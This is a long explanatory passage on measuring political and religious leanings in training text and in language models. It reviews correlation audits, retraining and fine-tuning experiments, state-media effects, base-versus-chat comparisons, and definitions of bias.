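Large language models need a different approach because two word counts are not enough to determine a political position. Xu and colleagues, whose survey data on 32 Supreme Court cases appeared earlier, measured positions in five public text collections: Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile.

For each case, the researchers searched the collections for the names of the parties and a few topic words. For *Baze v. Rees*, on execution by lethal injection, the search terms included "lethal injection" and "capital punishment", and Dolma yielded 206 documents. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour), or marked it as unrelated. The researchers took the average rating as the collection's position on the case. They measured a model's position by asking it the survey question 30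 times, using six versions of the prompt, and counting how often it sided with the Court. They then calculated the correlation between a collection's positions and a model's positions across the 32 cases.

| Model | Its training text | Correlation with that text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Dolma | 0.63 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | Dolma | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | RedPajama, approximately | 0.53 |
| T0 | C4, approximately | Not significant |
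| BLOOMZ | OSCAR and the Pile, approximately | Not significant |

The two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, provide the best evidence because they are the only models in the study that definitely trained on the exact text. Neither model's positions correlated significantly with the opinions of the public, of Democrats or of Republicans. With 32 cases, a correlation of 0.63 has a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.80. Differences in the text account for 32% to 40% of the variation in the OLMo models' positions (the squared correlations), so most of the variation has other sources, including errors in both measurements.

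One source of error is that Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents, is also one of the models under test. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a person's, at a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.76 between two people who rated the same documents. But if it tends to misread documents as supporting positions it favours, the same lean will appear in its answers and in the measurement of the text, and the two will correlate for that reason alone. This would also inflate the correlation for other models with a similar lean. Using several raters with different leanings would show how much this affects the results.

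The search terms could also skew the result. Some cases had fewer than 60 usable documents, while at least one had about 2,000, and the search left out documents longer than about 4,000 words. Xu and colleagues checked their averages by repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the documents, and the averages hardly changed. No handful of documents therefore determines a case's average, but different keywords might still have found documents with a different average position.

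OLMo showed no significant correlation with its post-training data, but this is very weak evidence that post-training had no effect. Only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the collection of example answers, and only 10 had any in the collection of rated answers.

### Testing whether one correlation is higher than another

If a model's correlation with its training text is significant and its correlation with the public is not, that does not show that the model follows the text more closely. With 32 cases, the threshold for significance is about 0.35, so correlations of 0.36 with the text and 0.34 with the public would fall on opposite sides of it despite being practically the same.

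We therefore need to test the difference itself. The usual test for two correlations assumes separate data, but here both use the same answers from the same model. Xu and colleagues used Williams' test, which allows for this. Call the model 1, the text 2 and the public 3, and let n be the number of cases:

t = (r₁₂ − r₁₃) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₂₃) / ( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (1 − r₂₃)³(r₁₂ + r₁₃)²/4 ) ]

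K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃

The formula printed in their paper mistakenly has 1 + r₁₂ instead of 1 + r₂₃. With 32 cases, t must exceed about 2.05 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and at 0.48 with Democrats. The t values in the table below depend on how closely RedPajama and Democrats agree with each other, and the figures used for that agreement are invented. The last row is an invented model for comparison.

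| Model and text | Model and people | Text and people | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 3.07 |

Llama's gap of 0.05 is far from significant in either case, and Xu and colleagues also found that it wasn't significant. We can't tell whether Llama is closer to its text or to Democrats. But both OLMo models were significantly closer to Dolma than to any of the groups of people.

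OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training text, but the model's positions, like OLMo's, were significantly closer to Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than to the survey respondents. These three collections correlate strongly with one another, so a model trained on any large sample of the web might match all of them. OLMo's match with Dolma could mean that it learned its positions from Dolma, but a model that had never seen Dolma might have matched it about as well.

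### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

A larger audit from 2026 covers political content in general instead of court cases. It examines the pre-training text of Olmo 3 (a later generation of OLMo), Falcon and Pythia, as well as two sets of post-training data for Olmo 3. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labeled samples of documents as left, neutral or right by the standards of American politics.

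| Text | Labelled left or right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Four pre-training collections | 5.4% on average | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| Example answers for post-training | 2.5% on average for both post-training sets | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers for post-training | (see above) | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six sets. The most lopsided set examined was the older OLMo 2's example answers, with 2,863 left-leaning texts and 242 right-leaning ones, a ratio of almost 12 to 1.

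Classifier errors could produce an imbalance like the one in the pre-training text. On hand-labelled news articles, the classifier labelled 14.1% of the neutral ones as left and 5.5% as right, a ratio of 2.6, which is at the top of the range in the table. If a collection had no slanted documents and 28% of it resembled neutral news articles, the classifier would label about 4% of the collection left and 1.5% right, which is nearly what the researchers found.

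I doubt that false positives explain most of the result, because few neutral documents in these collections resemble political news. When the researchers sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic. The group on government and elections had 658 documents, or about 2%. If errors occur mainly on such documents, they account for less than a tenth of the political labels. Even if smaller groups contained enough similar documents to triple the total, errors would account for about a quarter of the labels.

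The classifier also misses slanted documents, and these errors have the opposite effect. Qwen3.5-27B alone recognised 51% of the left-leaning news articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones. If the combined classifier has the same weakness, the true imbalance could be larger than the measured one. Hand-labelling a random sample of a few thousand documents from each collection would reduce this uncertainty more than further calculation would.

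As a further check, the researchers counted documents by news outlet, using a list of 94 outlets classified by the slant of their articles. Of the matched documents, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the collection. But 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so the left's share would be 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents. The researchers also ran the check only on documents that the classifier had labelled left or right, so it isn't independent of the classifier. The check provides some evidence for the direction of the imbalance but little evidence for its size.

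The labels also mix politics with religion. Christianity was one of the main topics among right-leaning documents but not among left-leaning ones, with "god", "jesus", "bible" and "faith" among its most typical words. The instructions to the classifier listed "traditional values" as a conservative position, so the classifier might label a sermon with no political message as right-leaning. Researchers who want to study parties and religions separately should label religious documents separately.

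### Do the positions match?

The same researchers also measured positions on eight policy issues, including immigration, the environment and the welfare state. They used a language model to classify each document as supporting or opposing a policy, then compared the balance of support and opposition with the answers of models trained on that text. The average correlation was 0.88.

| Model | Text | Correlation | 95% interval |
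|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Main pre-training text | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Text from the end of pre-training | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after preference training | Preferred and rejected answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

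The correlation of 0.88 is based on eight issues, while Xu and colleagues' 0.63 is based on 32. The 95% interval for the 0.88 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the two results are compatible. Pythia often failed to give a usable answer, which may explain its weak result.

The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, so the lean didn't begin in post-training. However, the base model's answers showed no significant position on two of the eight issues. Positions in the post-training example answers were significantly stronger than in the pre-training text on five issues, and those in the preference data were significantly stronger on three, so post-training could have strengthened the lean. The correlation rose only from 0.91 to 0.96, but it measures agreement and doesn't show whether the lean grew.

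The measured positions are less certain on economics than on social issues. When people labelled 200 Dolma documents for their position on free-market policy, more documents supported it than opposed it. The automatic count for the version of Dolma used in OLMo 2 gave the reverse, with 2,134 documents against and 681 in favour. Both counts could be right, since the researchers may have drawn the two samples differently, but whether the text leans for or against free-market policy evidently depends on which documents one counts. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), an audit of 15 topics in C4, also found a clear progressive lean on topics such as abortion and gay rights and a roughly even balance on economic ones. It too reports a correlation between the text's positions and models' answers.

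### What a high correlation can hide

The four pre-training collections have almost identical positions on the eight issues. Their correlations with one another range from 0.93 to 0.997, with the highest between RefinedWeb and the Pile. This similarity tightly limits what any comparison with a model can reveal. If Falcon, which trained on RefinedWeb, correlates with it at 0.88, then its correlation with the Pile must lie between 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon would therefore match the Pile, which it didn't train on, about as well as its own training text.

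To link a model's answers to its own training text, we would need issues on which the training collections differ. A researcher could identify these issues before looking at any model's answers, then check whether each model's answers match its own collection. A match would be much more convincing if models trained on different text gave different answers on the issues where their texts differ. A more direct way to test the link is to alter the text and retrain the model.

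Correlation also can't detect amplification, because it only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their average and spread. In this invented example, three models each correlate perfectly with the text.

| Left-leaning share (%) | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Model A | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
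| Model B | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Model C | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |

Model A has the same leanings as the text. Model B exaggerates the differences between issues and leans further left than the text on three of them. Model C leans right on every issue, although the text leans left on all of them. The correlation with the text is 1.0 for all three models, so reporting only the correlation would make them all appear faithful to their training text.

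To detect amplification, a researcher must measure the text and the model in the same units. This is fairly easy with a base model. The researcher has the model write several thousand documents from openings that occur in the training text, then runs the same classifier on these documents and on the real continuations. If 70% of the slanted real continuations lean left and 80% of the model's do, the model amplifies the pattern. Classifier errors affect both measurements, so they distort this comparison less than they would a comparison between documents and survey answers. The method is harder to apply to chat models, because they aren't trained only to continue documents.

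### Audits of religious content

No published audit seems to examine religion the way these studies examine politics. Existing audits of religion mostly count words or measure the sentiment of sentences that mention a group.

*The Pile* (2021), which introduced the text collection of the same name, lists words that appear unusually often near the names of religious groups. "Radical" often appears near "muslim", and "rational" near "atheist". "Religious" is also common near "atheist", presumably because people who discuss atheism also discuss religion, so nearby words can be weak evidence of what the writer thinks. The paper also compares the sentiment of the words around five groups' names. It is most positive for "Buddhist", followed by "Hindu", "Christian", "Atheist" and "Muslim".

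The ranking can be compared with the preference probe's results because GPT-J was trained on the Pile. In Tang and colleagues' results for GPT-J, Christianity had a much higher win rate than Islam, so the two religions are in the same order in the text and in the hidden vectors. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between religious associations in a training text and in a model's representations, but it is very weak evidence. The orders would match half the time by chance, and Islam's win rate is within the range that chance could produce with so few words.

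*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) makes a similar comparison using a model's answers. It repeats the UnQover test, in which a model has to choose between two people without any evidence. "Jewish" and "Arab" were among the most polarised ethnic groups in the test, with a bias in favour of "Jewish" and against "Arab". C4 showed the same order, with 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words around "Jewish" being positive, against 65.7% around "Arab". The researchers chose this pair because the model's bias was so strong, and one pair can't establish a relationship between the text and the model's bias. The pair is also an imperfect test of religious bias, because "Arab" is not a religion.

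The gap between the two groups was 7.5 points in C4 as a whole, 4.5 points in its New York Times articles, and zero in its Al Jazeera articles. The size of the gap in a training text therefore depends on which sources the developer includes.

Besides the differences in fear and joy, Kadan and colleagues found that anger words appeared most often with Jewish terms, but their flawed word lists make all of these figures hard to trust. By contrast, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which also provided Xu and colleagues' search tool, found that sentences with most religious, racial and gender terms were neutral or weakly positive on average, with little variation across several large collections. The main exception was "black", which had more negative sentences in every collection. That could reflect racism in the text, but "black" is also a colour, and an automatic sentiment tool may score the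 word itself as negative. Running such a tool on the group names alone first would help check for this problem.

Sentiment is a poor measure of a writer's position, since a sarcastic comment about a church may contain only pleasant words. A better audit would sample passages about each religion and have people judge whether the writer speaks well or badly of its members, reports on them neutrally, or describes something that happened to them. A language model could label more passages once its error rates for each religion were known. If it mislabeled neutral passages about one religion more often than about another, its errors would add a false difference between the religions.

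The comparison with the model should cover many groups. With 14 religious categories, as in the conversion study, a researcher could check whether the groups with the least favourable passages also score lowest on a preference probe. Even with 14 groups, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate because its weights, pre-training text and post-training data are all public, and researchers could run the same measurement on the base model and each later version.

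## Changing the training and measuring again

A close match between the lean of a training text and the lean of a model can't show that the text caused the model's lean. Large web collections are so similar that a model can match text it has never seen. The match could also arise because the people who write most of the web hold similar views to the people who rate chatbots' answers. To find the cause, a researcher has to change the training, keep everything else the same and measure the model again.

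Any further training changes a model, so a researcher needs a control to isolate the effect of the text's content. Suppose training on church newsletters raises Christianity's win rate by five points. The researcher should then give a second copy of the original model the same amount of training on unrelated text, such as gardening advice. If Christianity also gains four points in that copy, the content of the newsletters explains only one of the five. The researcher also has to repeat each run with different random seeds to see how much the result varies by chance.

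### Removing documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated how much each document in a collection contributes to an association:

document's contribution = association with all documents − association without that document

Training new vectors once for every article in a newspaper archive would take far too long, so researchers found a shortcut for GloVe, which learns word vectors from a table of how often words appear near each other. They subtract one document's counts from the table and estimate how the vectors of the words in the association test would change to fit the new counts, while holding the other trained values fixed. Then they recalculate the effect size with the changed vectors. Because the other values stay fixed, each word's vector can be estimated separately with a small calculation, which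 makes the method fast enough to cover the whole archive.

They checked the estimates by removing articles and retraining. In word representations trained on 20 years of New York Times articles, male words were closer to science and female words closer to the arts, with an average effect size of 1.14. Changing only the random seed shifted this figure by about 0.12, which would hide the effect of any single article, so they removed articles in sets. The estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the real changes. Across all their tests, removing 38 of the 40 sets chosen by the method changed the result significantly, compared with two of the 36 sets chosen at random, which is about what chance would produce. Removing the 1,000 New York Times articles that contributed most to the stereotype, 0.07% of the archive, reversed it.

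Most of the influential articles are unsurprising. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the association between men and science, as did a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. But some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so a search for the test words would have missed them. In a smaller collection from Wikipedia, removing the ten documents that looked most biased by simple counts lowered the effect size by 4%, while removing the ten that the method identified lowered it by 40%.

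The 0.07% figure partly reflects how the association test works. The vectors for rare words moved the most, especially those for "astronomy" and "hers", and the test gives a rare word the same weight as a common one. A few articles can therefore change the result while most of the vectors hardly move. Results from a list of religious words that includes "imam" or "rabbi" may be just as sensitive to a few articles.

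Brunet and colleagues tested associations with gender and compared musical instruments with weapons, but they did not test religion or politics. Their method would suit a study of the link between Islam and terrorism that Garg and colleagues found in the same newspaper. It could show whether the link depends on a few hundred reports of attacks or is spread across the coverage as a whole.

### Training further on partisan text

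Retraining a large language model without certain documents is usually too expensive, so researchers instead train a finished model a little longer on text they choose. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used six collections of similar size, three from news outlets and three from Reddit, with one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing collection from each source. They first filtered out likely hate speech to avoid creating hateful models.

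They measured each model with the Political Compass Test, which gives a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement in the test, and a classifier labeled whether the response agreed with the statement. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so they gave it a sentence with the verb missing and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose".

Models generally moved left after training on left-wing text and right after training on right-wing text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Using more text and more passes through it didn't push the model to the extremes. Partisan text at the end of training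 therefore does cause a lean, but typically of a few points at most on a 20-point scale.

Feng and colleagues then trained four of the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech, using the same examples for each. Their results by target group provide some of the limited evidence on how political text affects the treatment of religions. Higher scores mean better detection.

| Further training text | Hate against Muslims | Hate against Christians | Hate against Jews |
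|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.98 | 87.82 | 89.85 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.90 | 87.65 | 89.50 |
| Right-wing news | 88.68 | 89.62 | 89.74 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 89.26 | 87.65 | 89.00 |

After training on left-wing news, the model was about two points better at recognising hatred of Muslims than hatred of Christians, and after training on right-wing news it was one point worse. The result for right-wing Reddit doesn't fit this pattern, and the overall scores varied by up to 0.7 points between runs, so the evidence in the table is only suggestive.

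These experiments measured answers and classifications. The comparison of GPT-J with GPT-J-4chan showed that further training can also change a preference probe's readings of hidden vectors. All of these results show only how a text affects a model that is trained on it last, and a model tends to forget some of what it learned earlier. The same documents might have a much smaller effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens.

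### State-controlled media

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited training text and ran a training experiment. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long stretches of wording that matched these articles.

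About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this wording. The paper counts 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. A fairer comparison also counts copies of Wikipedia's wording on other sites, which lowers the ratio to 12.

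The researchers used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained each copy on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave every copy the same short post-training on English instructions, and used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers about Chinese politics with those of a version that had only the post-training.

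After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The web text is the control, like the gardening advice in the example above, and its effect means that some of the 80% comes from training on any Chinese text at all. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on web text still answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

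All the copies had the same post-training, so it can't explain the differences between them. A lean from the training text remained after post-training. But commercial post-training is much longer and includes ratings of answers, so it might remove more of the lean.

Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of the same effect. If state media shapes the Chinese part of the training text, answers to Chinese questions should favour the government more than answers to the same questions in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated so that they couldn't tell which language the question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Larger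 models showed a bigger gap. When a language model judged the answers, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

A comparison of 37 countries weakens the explanation that people who write in Chinese simply think better of China, with or without state media. Each country is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Asking questions in the national language produced more favourable answers about the government where the press was less free, but made little difference or had the opposite effect where it was freest. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, so the comparison shows only a correlation, but the training experiment makes a causal explanation plausible.

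### Seven base models and their chat versions

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl and colleagues, 2026) argues for the claim in its title. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts. But a model's maker chooses both its training text and its post-training, so comparing finished models from different regions can't separate their effects. Separating them requires comparing the same model before and after post-training.

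Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven such pairs, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote 79 short descriptions of conflicts between two countries and filled in the names from a set of eight, which makes 28 pairs of countries. In one conflict, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and that country shoots it down. The model has to choose which country, A or B, acted more justifiably.

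Like UnQover, the test named the two countries in each conflict in both orders and also asked the opposite question, which country acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent averaged over the two orders and kept only the 31 conflicts for which asking the opposite question reversed the answer in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language.

They report the results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. A model that gives China 80% and its opponent 20% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of log 4 = 1.39. With the percentages reversed, the log-odds are −1.39, and an even split gives 0.

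The table gives the results in English for the four Chinese models. The percentages in brackets are the average log-odds converted to probabilities.

| Model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) | −0.25 |

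Qwen's log-odds of siding with China rose by 3.06, which multiplies the odds by 21. (The paper's abstract reports an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 was the final odds.) The three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04 in log-odds. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved in the direction expected from their makers' home regions. That count alone isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125), but a test that also uses the size of the changes gives p = 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China, so the paper is much better evidence about Qwen than about Chinese models in general.

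Qwen's preference also appeared with invented countries. It rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, although its training text can't have included anything about either. An instruction to be neutral cut Qwen's score on the first question from 3.09 to 1.37.

But when Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, it picked China about as often as the opponent across 60 answers. Its log-odds at the moment of choosing still favoured China, at 0.84, and Bladon and Bent attribute the even split to position effects that cancelled out. The 2.91 figure comes from forced one-letter answers, so it probably overstates how strongly Qwen would favour China in a conversation.

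### Surveys and political tests

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it. They measured how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to make the two match. Suppose a question has four answers, half of a group choose the first and half the second, and the model puts all its probability on the first. Half of the probability has to move one step out of a possible three, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83.

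| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.001 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
| AI21 j1-grande (base) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.008 |

The base models were closest to moderates. OpenAI's post-trained model, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals, while AI21's stayed closest to moderates but moved slightly toward liberals. Text-davinci-003 also became much less similar to every group. It typically put over 99% of its probability on one answer, and no group of people is that unanimous. The companies published little about how they made these models, so we can't be sure that each pair is the same model before and after post-training.

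Among religious groups, the base models' answers were most like those of Protestants and Catholics, while the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of people with no religion, or with one other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. The people these post-trained models matched were also liberal and well educated, and Santurkar and colleagues point out that they resemble the workers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model. That could explain the change, but the researchers had no data on who rated answers for the later models. On questions about religion itself, even the most liberal models gave answers more like those of conservatives.

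Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and five base models. Most tests placed the chat models left of centre. The base models scored near the centre, as random answers would, and on average 42% of their replies were unusable. A person who checked the software's classifications of the base models' replies agreed with only 56% of them. Rozado calls the result for base models inconclusive, which seems right.

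Random answers pull any score toward the middle. If a base model understood only 40% of the questions, took the left-wing side on 80% of those, and guessed at random on the rest, its score would be 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62%. A researcher could easily mistake that score for near neutrality.

In a second study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) used methods that suit base models better. The models wrote policy recommendations and comments on public figures. Rozado then counted phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, classified the recommendations by political leaning, and measured how warmly the models wrote about politicians on each side. On all three measures, the base models leaned slightly left and the chat models further left. On political tests, the base models again scored at the centre.

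The 2024 study also shows that a small amount of further training can shift a chat model's political lean. Rozado trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on left-wing magazines, books and sample answers, and another on right-wing ones, using about 7 million tokens for each. Both ended up on the intended side. Post-training could therefore have created the lean found in chat models, but this experiment doesn't show that it did.

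### A lean from training on facts

Post-training can create or bring out a political lean even when its examples aren't about politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the chat model learns to write high-scoring ones. They first tested three existing reward models trained on human ratings, and all three scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones on the same topics.

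Then they trained their own reward models, using only true and false statements. They used base models of three sizes and four collections of facts, which made 12 combinations. They removed the political examples they found, which made up about 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others. The reward models still preferred left-wing statements in 11 of the 12 combinations. The preference was strongest on topics such as labour unions and renewable energy. Right-wing statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty.

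The false statements may have shared stylistic features with the right-wing ones, such as more negations. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that sees only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean consistently for only one of the four collections, which a language model had written. A language model also wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-wing ones sound more like plain facts.

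This experiment closely resembles a probe, because it teaches a model to separate true from false and then applies the result to politics. Kozlowski and colleagues did this with truth probes, which rated most liberal positions as true. If the base model already represented left-wing claims as more like true ones, training on facts would reveal that. The post-training examples would then be neutral, and the lean would come from the original training text. The results fit this explanation, but nobody measured the base models' leanings on these statements.

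### Which stage creates the lean?

Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates the lean. By contrast, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, but more weakly. The two studies covered different topics and used different methods of questioning.

| Study | Subject | How base models answered | Result for base models |
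|---|---|---|---|
| Bladon and Bent | Conflicts between countries | One letter | Mostly close to neutral |
| Santurkar and colleagues | US survey questions | One letter | Closest to moderates |
| Rozado, 2024 | Political tests | Choice from a list | Near the centre, like random answers |
| Rozado, 2025 | US policies and politicians | Free text | Slight lean to the left |
| *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* | Eight policy issues | Continuation of a prompt | Same direction as chat versions, but weaker |

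Base models look neutral when they have to choose from a list but lean slightly left when they can write their own answers. The writing test suits them better because they learn to continue documents. So for policies, the better evidence is that a weak left lean exists before post-training and grows during it.

Models' leanings on countries may have a different source from their leanings on policies. Chat models from many companies lean the same way on policies, as one would expect if they learned this from similar web text, although similar post-training could also produce it. On China, they lean in different directions depending on the maker. Text that all the makers share can't explain this difference, so it must come from something particular to each maker. Qwen's base and chat versions suggest that, for Qwen, that something is post-training.

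Even for countries, the base models aren't quite neutral. All seven scored below zero for China in English, from −0.15 to −1.47. If each model were equally likely to score above or below zero, all seven would fall on the same side only once in 64 times. All seven also became more favourable to China when the question was in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81. Waight and colleagues predict this language effect from the training text, and here it appears before any post-training, with the possible exception of GLM, whose published base model may already have been trained on some instructions. The models share much of their training text and answered the same scenarios, so their results aren't independent. Still, the text seems to produce a small lean about countries too, which post-training can outweigh.

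### No preference, or none expressed?

The "human" explanation in Bladon and Bent's title depends on what a score near zero means. The base version of Qwen may have no preference about China, or it may have one that the test doesn't bring out. Bladon and Bent say their results can't rule out the second possibility.

Qwen's base model put 99.8% of its probability on A or B, so it at least followed the format. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% there, so its score means very little. But a model can follow the format without responding to the content of the question. If it ignores the countries and always favors A, averaging over the two orders gives exactly zero, the same score as a model that compares the countries and favors neither.

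The filter for reversed answers doesn't settle this either. Fourteen models and three languages make 42 combinations, and a conflict stays in if the answers reverse in 30 of them. If they reverse in all 21 chat-model combinations, they need to reverse in only 9 of the 21 base-model combinations for the conflict to stay in. Reporting the reversal rate for each base model separately would help.

A better check would use conflicts with an obvious answer, such as a country bombing a hospital without provocation. If the base model scores strongly against the attacker in those conflicts but near zero for China in general, it probably has no strong preference about China. If it scores near zero on both, the test doesn't work on that model.

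Probing hidden vectors avoids the problem, because a probe doesn't need the model to answer well. A researcher could train one probe on the base version of Qwen and another on the chat version, using conflicts that have an obvious answer, and then apply both to the conflicts between named countries. Researchers could do the same with religions or parties. Each version needs its own probe, because a direction from the chat model may mean something else in the base model, as Tam warned. In the closest result so far, from Gilg and colleagues' project, the base model's vectors already held much of the information that predicts the chat model's choices between tasks. That result makes an unexpressed preference about countries or religions more plausible, but doesn't show that one exists.

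Measuring how much pretraining and post-training each contribute to a bias would require changing both. In this invented example, a researcher trains four models, one for each combination of two versions of the pretraining text and two kinds of post-training, and measures how often each model's answers favor Religion A.

| | Post-training 1 | Post-training 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 50% | 60% |
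| Text 2 | 58% | 68% |

The second text adds 8 points under either kind of post-training, and the second kind of post-training adds 10 points with either text. If the last figure were 80% instead, post-training would be strengthening something the model had learned from the second text. The experiment on scripted Chinese news fills in one column of such a table, since it varied the text and kept the post-training the same. Filling in the other column would take a small open model and a second set of example answers. Probing the base models as well would show whether their vectors already differed while their answers still looked the same.

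## Deciding whether a pattern learned from the text is a bias

Even if these experiments show that a model learned its unfavourable associations with a religion entirely from its training text, people who accept that finding can still disagree about whether the associations are a bias. The disagreement is partly about what "bias" means, but it also affects what a developer should do about the model.

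### Associations as information

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" in a neutral sense common in machine learning, to mean any prior information that a system brings to a new case. In this sense the association between flowers and pleasant words is a bias, and so is almost everything else in word vectors. They call a bias a prejudice only if it does harm. Harmful and harmless associations look the same in the vectors, so an algorithm can't separate them, and someone who knows the society has to judge their consequences.

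They also show that associations can hold accurate information about the world. For 50 occupations, they measured how much closer each occupation's vector lay to female words, such as "she" and "sister", than to male ones. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. For first names used by both men and women, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. Here too, a high correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration, but the vectors clearly held a good deal of information about who does which job.

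Whether such an association is useful or unfair depends on the task. A historian working out from old job advertisements whether men or women did a certain job needs it, but an employer choosing between applicants shouldn't use it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues are therefore sceptical of removing associations from the vectors. They would rather have a system that represents the world as it is and learns separately how to treat people, as humans can.

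This argument works best for occupations, because a model's associations can be compared with statistics. If a model associates one religion with "good" more than another, the association can be accurate only as a record of what people wrote, which doesn't show that their attitude is correct. In the published version of the paper, Caliskan and colleagues describe text as holding "accurate imprints of our historic biases".

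*Algorithmic Bias* (Johnson, 2020) makes a more general, philosophical case for the neutral definition. Any system that generalises from limited evidence needs assumptions that go beyond that evidence. For example, a robot that receives only flat images may have to assume that light comes from above to work out the shapes of objects. A learner with no biases couldn't learn anything, so calling a model biased isn't in itself a criticism.

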